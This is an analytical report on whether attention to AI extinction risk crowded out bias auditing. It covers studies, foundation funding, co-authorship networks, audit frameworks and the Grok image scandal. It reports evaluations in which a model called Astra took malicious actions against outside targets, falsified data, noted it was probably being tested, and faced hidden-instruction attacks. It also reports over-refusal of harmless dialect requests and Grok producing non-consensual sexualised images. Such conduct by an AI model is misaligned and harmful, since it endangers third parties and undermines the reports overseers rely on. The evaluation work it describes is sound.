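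Reuel and colleagues also looked at reports that developers had produced with METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, but left them out of the study because the evaluators had examined other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore has no figures on capability testing, so nobody can use it to check whether bias reporting fell most where capability testing grew most. But the reason for the exclusion is evidence that leading frontier evaluators seldom test for bias.

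The Astra card fits this pattern. OpenAI names three outside testers in its sections on robustness and alignment:

- Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while working. At least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios after 15 attempts, compared with 27% for the previous model.
- The UK institute gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulated network that seemed to have been connected to the internet by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as slipping harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.
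- Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one of them, a research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs.

The UK institute, Gray Swan and Apollo were all looking for security failures or misbehaviour by the model, and none of their tests compares how Astra treats different groups of people. The UK institute had lost its mandate to look for bias by then. Gray Swan and Apollo specialise in other kinds of testing, so a developer that wants a bias audit would presumably hire someone else.

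Time is one resource the two kinds of testing could compete for. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could run tests in bulk and read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo thought this was too little time to conclude much from the low rates of misbehaviour, especially since Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Spending one of those days on CVs would have taken a third of Apollo's time away from work that few others can do.

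Apollo's limited time explains why it didn't test for bias, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave bias out of the outside testing. OpenAI could have invited a bias auditor for the same three days without affecting Apollo's work.

Bias auditors also depend less on developers' permission, since they can learn a lot by querying a released model as any customer would. This helps explain why outsiders produce so much of the published evidence on bias, while frontier evaluators concentrate on what they can examine only with permission. The division is partly sensible, but the bias results come out after companies have started using the model. Outsiders also tend to test well-known models, so if an employer's screening tool runs on an obscure one, there may be no published bias tests of it.

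A model that can detect when it is being tested is a problem for bias auditors too. It might recognise a well-known set of questions about stereotypes and be more careful when answering them than when ranking real applicants.

Even a good test of the model covers only part of the product. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that auditors mostly examine either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside, and miss what happens between the two. The paper imagines an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up the employee's messages about deadlines, another classifies this as a crisis, and a third generates a crisis response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, though each component worked roughly as its maker intended.

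Hiring software could go wrong in the same way. The model's developer might train it to be cautious about gaps in work history, the software vendor might tell it to reward steady employment, and the employer might set a high cut-off. Together these choices could screen out many women who had taken time off to raise children, even if the model had passed its bias test before release. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace such combinations as well as test models. Auditors would need access to the developer, the vendor and the employer to do this, and neither New York's bias auditors nor OpenAI's outside testers usually have access to all three.

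## Evidence on attention, money and researchers

The typical report on a new model contained less about bias in 2025 than in 2023, but developers' reports can't show whether attention, money or people had moved to frontier risks. A few researchers have looked for such a move more directly by studying what people worry about after reading about extinction, what people search for online, and who writes papers with whom. Foundations have also published enough about their grants for a rough comparison.

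### Why attention might be limited

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how displacement would happen. The essay, a response to the extinction statement of May 2023, argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, funders have to choose what to support, and public attention tends to concentrate on one subject. It concludes that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from problems such as biased decisions, lost privacy and the effects on workers.

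Its four authors, one of them a vice president at Google, compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more urgent. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very improbable, which the people who signed the statement deny.

Richards and his colleagues also point to a conflict unrelated to scarce attention. A rule against releasing models openly might help keep a dangerous AI under control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Such a rule would hinder a bias auditor who wanted to look inside a model, even if bias audits were well funded.

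But they accept that talk of rogue AI can draw policymakers and the public to AI safety in general, and that some research, such as work on detecting manipulation, would help with both kinds of risk. This weakens the word "necessarily", because if total attention can grow, attention to bias could rise or fall.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they all sounded alike.

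Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about extinction.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people, US) | May (3,000, US and UK) | June (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
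| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made participants more worried about extinction. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in February they slightly increased it. In June, participants rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones.

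Most of the smaller effects could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only clear results in the table were the two increases for existential harm and February's increase for immediate harm.

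In May, people who had read about extinction seemed to think that immediate harms would matter less. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance (an adjusted P-value of 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this. It found a small increase, and its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in May were British and none were in June, so extinction headlines might still have had this effect in Britain.

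Hoes and Gilardi's study is the best evidence available on public attention, and it counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It is much weaker evidence about officials, funders and auditors. A participant can rate both risks highly without choosing between them, but a minister with one team of testers has to decide what they will test. The study also had people rank risks and asked about signing a petition, which are closer to real choices, but the main article relies on the ratings. Participants also read only five headlines, once, which is very different from following months of news coverage.

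The public also doesn't set the UK institute's remit, so Peter Kyle could remove bias from it even if British voters were as worried about bias as before. Hoes words her claim fairly carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

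Some critics worry mainly about how talk of AI catastrophe influences people in power. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that calculations about distant catastrophes look precise and neutral, which can make them attractive to powerful decision-makers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of surveillance by technology companies, the claim that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts both regulators and the public from concentrated power. Testing the claim about regulators would require running the experiment on them.

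### What people searched for

In late 2023, an AI governance analyst looked for signs of displacement in Google searches made since January 2022. The analyst was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, so they had a reason to hope the distraction argument was wrong.

The difficulty is that a big event such as the release of GPT-4 makes people search for extinction and bias at the same time. The analyst therefore adjusted for general interest in AI and estimated how searches on other topics changed when searches about extinction rose. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much searches for a topic usually vary. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation:

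- searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation that Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3;
- searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, though the true effect could have been zero;
- searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3.

The analyst's summary was more reassuring than the results. It concluded that copyright was the only topic that might have lost attention, but the same estimates show a small fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that just excludes zero. This does not prove displacement, especially since searches for "AI ethics" were higher overall after the spring of 2023 than before.

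The method is also weak, as the analyst admits. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search at once. It also produced at least one odd result, that interest in extinction slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The result for Buolamwini's organisation could also be wrong.

Several critics, including Whittaker and Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster around the time that extinction was in the news, which shows that the dispute didn't keep them from being heard. But many of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction, and may never read about present-day harms such as those from hiring tools.

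The analyst's evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as frontier models, which counts against displacement. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects linked to extinction, which the analyst accepted as weak evidence of displacement.

### Jobs and children get more attention than extinction

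The risk of extinction may never have held much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. The team found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

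Trippenbach and his colleagues want governments to reduce existential risk. They recommend that campaigners talk about present-day harms to jobs, relationships and mental health, because public pressure on those subjects could lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners follow this advice, worry about extinction will increase publicity for present-day harms.

That publicity might not help bias auditors. The team says bias, like job disruption and extinction, can seem abstract and remote from daily life, unlike a child's suicide. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Discrimination by software may therefore lose more attention to other present-day harms than to extinction. The UK institute's and OpenAI's choices of which present-day harms to test fit this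 pattern.

### Grants to the critics' own organisations

If worry about extinction drew money away from present-day harms, the critics' organisations should have been among the first to notice. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American charities, support several of them. The table adds up the new grants both foundations made in 2021 and in 2023 (up to the autumn) to the Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and AI for the People, a non-profit concerned with racial justice in technology.

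| Recipient | New grants in 2021 | New grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
| DAIR | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total rose by about 7%, but American prices rose by about 12% over the same two years, so it was roughly flat in real terms. The Algorithmic Justice League received much more, and the other two received less. DAIR opened in December 2021, so some of its earlier money probably covered startup costs, and its three-year Ford grant from that year was still running.

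These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so decisions from August 2023 may reflect what they thought before the pause letter. MacArthur may have made its 2023 grants before the letter. The figures also cover only three organisations, a small part of a field that includes universities, newsrooms and civil rights groups.

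None of the three organisations does only audits. Gebru's institute, for example, also researches labour and language technology, so a bigger grant to it may not pay for any bias audits.

### Large pledges, few of them for audits

The sums in later announcements are much larger, but it isn't clear that any of the $200 million from ten foundations that Kamala Harris announced in November 2023 was new. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) says the foundations "will invest" the money, but the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes them as "already investing" it. If MacArthur's wording is right, the announcement may have added nothing to what the foundations were spending on present-day harms.

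The foundations' five priorities range from protecting democracy to developing international rules. Only one, which includes accountability for the companies that build and use AI, comes close to auditing. The foundations also looked beyond present-day harms. The Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* refers to steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

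In October 2025 ten foundations, several of them from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI, a programme worth $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the foundations as supporting the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The $500 million is not directly comparable with the $200 million pledged in 2023, because the earlier pledge had no timetable and the foundations may have counted some of the same grants in both.

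Much less had reached applicants by 2026. *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million* (Cummings, 2026), a blog post for grant seekers, reports that Humanity AI had awarded $8 million to 12 organisations by May and set aside $10 million for an open competition. When Humanity AI (2026) opened that competition in September, it invited proposals on education, on labour and the economy, and on the humanities, arts and culture. A parents' group could perhaps apply for money to examine a school's essay-grading software, but a group that wanted to audit bank lending would struggle to fit the criteria.

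The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised more than all of them. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), it will spend $1 billion within a year on health research and on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* describes an initial $250 million for the work on jobs and the economy. In October 2026, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits, including arts groups and newsrooms.

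A lot of new money is going to work on AI's effects on society, some of it from the non-profit that controls a leading frontier developer. None of these announcements includes a figure for bias audits. A foundation could spend more every year on AI and society while spending less on audits, for instance by moving money from testing loan software to supporting artists. Bias auditing would then lose funding for reasons unrelated to frontier auditing.

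### Who pays for frontier testing

The best-known private donors on the other side are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Its $336 million for AI safety went more to research than to audits.

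The AI Safety Fund is closer to frontier auditing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with Tallinn and other donors, and put in more than $10 million, largely for outside researchers to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. That is about three times what Ford and MacArthur gave the three organisations in the table that year, though comparing a fund for a whole field with grants to three groups is of limited use.

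Governments have also paid for frontier testing. Britain gave its Taskforce £100 million, more than ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund. This was public money, so no foundation had to divert it from bias audits. The companies that started the fund were not major funders of bias audits either. Both sums probably lowered the share of audit money that goes to bias without reducing the total spent on it.

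Competition for money would be most direct inside a foundation that funds both kinds of work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation contributed to the AI Safety Fund and belongs to Humanity AI. This shows that a funder can support both causes at once, but not whether it would have given more to one without the other.

Money for security can even go to the critics. The Hewlett Foundation's *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* (April 2026) listed the recipients of $10 million in grants for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. One of them was the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had complained that distant risks were a distraction. A security grant helps one of the main critics keep operating, though it won't necessarily pay for work on discrimination.

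### Researchers in separate camps

Roytburg and Miller studied whether AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers work together. They began with more than 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for keywords, and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two.

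They then drew a network of authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. About 83% of the links joined authors from the same category, more than expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism that weakens both fields.

The gap is real but slightly narrower than it sounds. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used terms from both fields in their papers. By one of the study's measures, safety and ethics researchers were also no further apart than ethics researchers were from one another. A chain of up to five co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers.

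Two research groups can be separate without one displacing the other. Suppose a university has 40 people who study bias and 10 who study hacking by AI, and the two groups never write papers together. If it hires 90 more people to study hacking, the groups are just as separate and nobody has stopped studying bias. If 20 of the bias researchers switch to hacking instead, bias research loses half its staff. The share of collaborations that stay within one group could be the same in both cases.

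Researchers who switched would tend to have mixed records, with papers in both fields. The 51% could therefore include many who left work on bias for work on frontier models, went the other way, or always did both. Roytburg and Miller have the names and dates needed to tell these groups apart. Someone could check what everyone who published on fairness before 2023 published afterwards, and compare them with researchers in a field that frontier models had barely touched.

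It is also uncertain whether ethics research itself shrank. The almost equal totals cover six years, so they don't show whether ethics was ahead in 2020 and far behind by 2025. The 2025 data are incomplete because the researchers didn't yet have that year's papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. A drop in either field that year could be due to the missing papers.

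The totals also depend on where Roytburg and Miller looked. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the one that specialises in secure and trustworthy AI supplied only 112. They also left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, and many safety researchers publish such papers. A wider search might well have found more safety papers than ethics papers.

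Both categories also include work other than auditing. Safety papers include work on making models easier to interpret, and ethics papers include work on copyright and deepfakes. Even a complete count for every year would show only roughly how research on bias audits changed, and would miss audits by consultants, journalists and regulators.

### Is the complaint really about rivalry?

Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the dispute isn't about resources. They point out that few people would call reports of police incompetence a distraction from police corruption. A newspaper that finds readers for one of these subjects will probably print more about the other and cut something unrelated. If extinction and bias are both stories about AI going wrong, they argue, attention to one should increase attention to the other.

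On this theory, the cases differ because the same people usually complain about both kinds of bad policing, while the people who worry about extinction and those who worry about bias belong to different and often hostile groups. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that the people who warned about it were right and that people like Gebru, who dismissed it, were wrong. The first group then gains respect on every question about AI, including bias, and its critics lose respect. Calling extinction a distraction is a way of resisting this, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

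The theory fits the bitterness of the argument, but it is a guess about motives. It also describes another way displacement could happen. Officials who trust one group will tend to ask it for advice and hire its members. If safety researchers seldom work with people who measure discrimination, the new hires may not think to test for it. The organisations that wrote to Gina Raimondo in 2024 had a similar worry when NIST quickly hired specialists in novel risks.

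Critics would probably answer that they call extinction a distraction because they think the warnings are wrong, and that they would object to neglecting real harms for a false threat even if they liked the people warning of it. This answer is more convincing for extinction than for hacking, because testers have watched models break into computer systems.

They also think the warnings are harmful in themselves. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who promote AI and people who fear extinction both reinforce the idea that AI has "supreme capabilities". An official who accepts that idea may worry about how to control a highly capable system and forget to ask whether a mediocre one should decide who gets a loan. This would be a reason to object to extinction warnings even if they didn't reduce funding for bias auditors.

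At least one prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about distraction. Narayanan, who is known for attacking exaggerated claims about AI, said after Hoes and Gilardi published their results that he had been wrong, and that he had come to think so more than a year earlier. He noted that their study concerned individual opinions rather than groups that lobby governments, but he thought the fear of distraction had proved mistaken for those groups too. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

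Some people on the safety side now make the opposite complaint, that their association with ethics made "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration. But most of the safety work at NIST continued under the name "security".

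## Whether one audit system can serve both aims

Narayanan thinks the safety and ethics camps have often helped each other unintentionally. He and other researchers want to help both deliberately, by giving everyone who tests AI models the same legal protection and the same way to report what they find. Bias auditors and frontier auditors face many of the same obstacles, such as a developer that won't show them enough or a client that wants a favourable report. If one set of rules removed these obstacles for both, money spent on frontier auditing would also make bias audits easier, and growth in either kind of auditing would threaten the other less.

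### What both kinds of auditor need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for shared access. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, she can also examine the model's inner workings and retrain it. With "outside-the-box" access, she can see the training data, code, documents and results of the developer's own tests.

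Black-box tests can mislead both kinds of auditor. A hiring model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing anything else. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the knowledge, which someone could bring out by retraining the model on a few examples. Documents about how a model was trained also help. If they show that the people who rated its answers had similar backgrounds, a bias auditor has a good idea of where to start looking.

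Developers worry that auditors with this much access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run tests through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. The company's own employees may be a bigger risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. A developer that has built a secure room for frontier auditors could let a bias auditor use it at little extra cost.

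But bias auditors would gain less from the room. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and notes that it shows the auditor how the system behaves in practice and allows the same test to be used on any model. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, asking the model more questions generally helped auditors measure bias more than looking inside it did, unless the developer was cheating. A bias auditor also needs the employer's records of who applied and who got an interview, which OpenAI doesn't have. Better access to developers would therefore solve most of a frontier auditor's access problem but only part of a bias auditor's.

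Legal protection is easier for the two kinds of audit to share. Outside researchers do much of their testing after a model's release, through ordinary customer accounts. To the company, a researcher who tries to get racist answers or instructions for a weapon looks much like a customer who wants them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They asked developers for a legal safe harbour, under which a company wouldn't sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which the company wouldn't suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least give them a proper appeal. Universities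 or non-profits could vouch for the researchers, so that the company couldn't choose only friendly ones.

Favouritism was already a concern. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. That impression comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI did, but it alone could make a researcher hesitate to publish something unwelcome to the company.

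Auditors also need to hear about failures. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is difficult because every organisation has its own reporting form. They compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. The researchers built a single form that accepts any kind of flaw, from biased output to a security hole, and can send the report to several developers and databases at once.

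This would suit a security researcher well, but it would do less for a woman whose CV a model has marked down. She sees only her own rejection, and the bias shows up only when somebody compares thousands of applicants. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from developers, universities, safety groups and similar bodies. Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, took part, but no organisation on the list mainly represents job applicants, tenants or people on benefits.

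Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, where they propose a single board to set and keep revising the standards for how auditors conduct both ethics and safety audits. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, then the ability to read images, then to make them, so a standard written for the first version wouldn't have covered most of what the last one could do. The lead author works for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, so support for a joint system doesn't come only from people who study bias.

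### The company, the model and the product

A joint system needs a way to divide the work. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including its procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities. A model audit tests the model before anyone builds a product on it. An application audit examines a particular product, both before release and while people use it.

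The model auditor passes a list of the model's weaknesses to the application auditor, who checks whether the company selling the product has dealt with them. Records of what went wrong with the product then go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks whether the developer acts on them.

The table shows what an auditor might ask at each level.

| Harm | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
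|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Does the developer know where its training data came from? | Does the model rank identical CVs differently when the name changes? | What is the impact ratio among real applicants? |
| Leaks of personal data | How did the developer collect and protect the data? | Can testers extract personal details from the model? | Does the product reveal one user's information to another? |
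| Sexual images of real people | Who approved the image tool, and on what evidence? | Will the model make such images? | Can users make and publish them in the finished product? |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Who can use the model with its safeguards off? | How much does the model help an attacker? | Do the product's filters stop such requests? |
| Loss of control | Who can stop the developer's own agents? | Does the model deceive testers or evade monitoring? | What can the agent reach on the customer's network? |

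Mökander and colleagues use a list of six kinds of risk that includes discrimination, privacy and misuse but not loss of control, so the last row extends their scheme. They think that model audits can trace some bias to the training data, but that application audits are better for assessing discrimination because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country's laws. They expect governance audits to help most directly with misuse and leaks.

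Under this scheme, the developer's auditor can test for bias already in the model, and the employer's auditor can measure the rest. The two auditors needn't work for the same firm. Mökander and colleagues point out that a governance auditor has to understand how companies work, a model auditor needs technical skill, and an application auditor needs to know the field in which people use the product.

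They also recommend governance and model audits for every developer but application audits only for some products. This is understandable because there are far more products than developers. But a government short of money might pay for governance and model audits and postpone application audits, from which a bias auditor learns the most. Existing laws are already uneven. Illinois requires a governance audit about catastrophic risk, New York City requires an application audit about bias, and neither auditor has to send her findings to the other.

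Even a complete set of audits might miss harm that arises between the levels. Neumann and Singh add that each company usually sees only the parts it controls. Publishing the model's inner workings wouldn't fully solve this, because the software around the model could stay secret.

### What the two research fields have in common

Roytburg and Miller's network study found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. To find out whether the two groups at least study the same problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and sorted them by the risks they address and the remedies they propose.

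AI ethics and AI safety researchers share several concerns that matter to auditors: models that nobody can explain, tests that don't measure what they are supposed to, poor records of training data, models that fail on unfamiliar data, and deliberate misuse. They often want the same evidence for different reasons. One good set of training data records would serve both an ethics researcher looking for stolen or abusive material and a safety researcher who wants to know whether the model has memorised the data.

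The fields also differ in ways that shared records wouldn't change. In this collection, only ethics researchers wrote about racial disparities or people who can't appeal an automated decision, and only safety researchers wrote about AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged" from the other field. This is less troubling than it sounds, because a paper could mention the other field in passing and still count as disengaged, and a study of errors in facial recognition has little need to discuss bioweapons. The classification is also somewhat unreliable. A language model did the scoring, and its initial agreement with the researchers was only moderate. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the improvement doesn't independently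 confirm the model's scoring.

In each field, about three-quarters of the other 163 papers raised the question of what evaluations can establish. Ethics researchers complained that many standard tests don't clearly define what they measure, and safety researchers found that a method meant to detect whether a model believes a statement might only be detecting the word "not". An agreed way to judge the quality of a test would help both kinds of auditor, and neither would have to share the other's priorities.

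Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also point to safeguards that interfere with each other. Earlier researchers had found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Suppose a developer makes its model refuse anything that looks like a request for attack code, and the model starts refusing harmless requests in African American English more often. A frontier auditor would record an improvement, while a bias auditor would record a new problem and might not know its cause. Someone who had both results would see that the same safeguard caused both. This may be the best reason to join the two kinds of audit, because separate auditors could easily miss such a conflict, however well funded they were.

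Nobody seems to be doing much of this work yet. Of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, none dealt with making models resistant to attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

### Whom a confidential audit leaves out

Confidentiality limits what auditors can tell the people a system affects. The original version of the three-level scheme, *Auditing large language models* (2023), notes that companies don't usually publish governance audit reports. It justifies deep, confidential access partly on safety grounds, because auditors should examine high-risk projects that a company wouldn't discuss in public. Confidentiality makes sense for a project involving pathogens, but if bias auditors work under the same agreements, a civil rights organization may never learn which groups they compared or what they found.

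Bias auditors weren't very open to begin with. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people in 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or closely related work. Of the 152 who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Forty-six auditors answered a question about how they dealt with the people most at risk of harm. Nineteen (41%) said that involving these people was critical, but only two of the 46 (4%) linked to any document showing that they had done it.

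The missing documents don't prove that the other 17 were exaggerating. Some had signed confidentiality agreements with clients, and when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven supplied any documentation. The survey also concentrated on professional auditors, most of them in the United States and Europe, and didn't systematically include audits that communities run themselves. Still, fewer than half of the auditors called involvement critical, even though saying so wouldn't have obliged them to do anything.

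Auditors who do consult people may not know what to do with the answers. One head of internal audit at a social media company had seen plenty of "feel-good moments" in workshops, but none that changed a model, its code or its data.

The survey came out before anyone was paying for frontier audits on a large scale, so frontier auditors didn't cause this problem. They could make it worse, though, if governments treat their methods as the model for all audits. A virologist with a security clearance is well suited to grade answers about pathogens but has no special knowledge of what happens to a family when a benefits system wrongly cuts off its money. Manheim and colleagues want a single standards board. They accept that people harmed by algorithms rarely have a say in writing standards, and they want the board to include them, but they don't explain who would choose these representatives or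 what would happen when the companies outvoted them.

A joint system could keep dangerous findings secret and still publish the impact ratios. People who have lost benefits or been turned down for jobs could help decide which harms to test for and which groups to compare, without needing access to the model's internals.

### Why some safety advocates want separate systems

People worried about extinction have their own reasons to keep the two aims apart. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks lend fairly. He argues that these are different problems and that people think better about them separately. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly asked people to name the specific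 harm they mean, such as deepfakes.

An audit standard should specify what counts as failing. An auditor who has to certify that a model is "safe" in every sense can't say what would fail, but she can check a model against a specified impact ratio and hacking threshold.

The auditors could still share one system. A fire inspector and a hygiene inspector apply different rules to the same restaurant, and a city can give both the right to enter the kitchen. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about words, while Albergotti's is about institutions. He compares AI safety to the American agency that protects workers from injury, and asks readers to imagine it also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who have lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions, more than any agency could do well.

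The comparison is fair, but dividing the work between agencies is reasonable only when both can do their part. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has withdrawn its guidance on AI, and the chair of Britain's equality commission calls lack of resources the greatest obstacle to regulating AI.

Albergotti also worried that conservatives would come to see all AI safety work as "woke". A year later NIST dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness", but only the safety work came back, under the name "security". Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk could reasonably conclude that separating safety from fairness works. But it worked for frontier testing partly because officials who disliked fairness work could drop it and keep the testing, which is what a supporter of bias audits would fear.

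Alondra Nelson, who led work on an AI Bill of Rights in Biden's White House, told Albergotti that he had the history backwards, because "safety" had always covered a mixture of problems and the British institute was trying to narrow it. She is right that academics and technology companies had used the word broadly for years, but others had used it narrowly for just as long, and an auditor can't decide what to test based on which usage came first.

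### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, many people on the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied, showing the women in bikinis or underwear and posting the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

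These estimates come from a critic of X, and the larger one counts images rather than victims. Some of the images show invented people, some may show adults who had consented, and one woman could appear in many. But even if only a small fraction showed real people who hadn't consented, the victims would number in the thousands. Most were women, and many had done nothing except post a photograph of themselves.

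Regulators reacted faster than they usually do. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The European Commission opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers, and then said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

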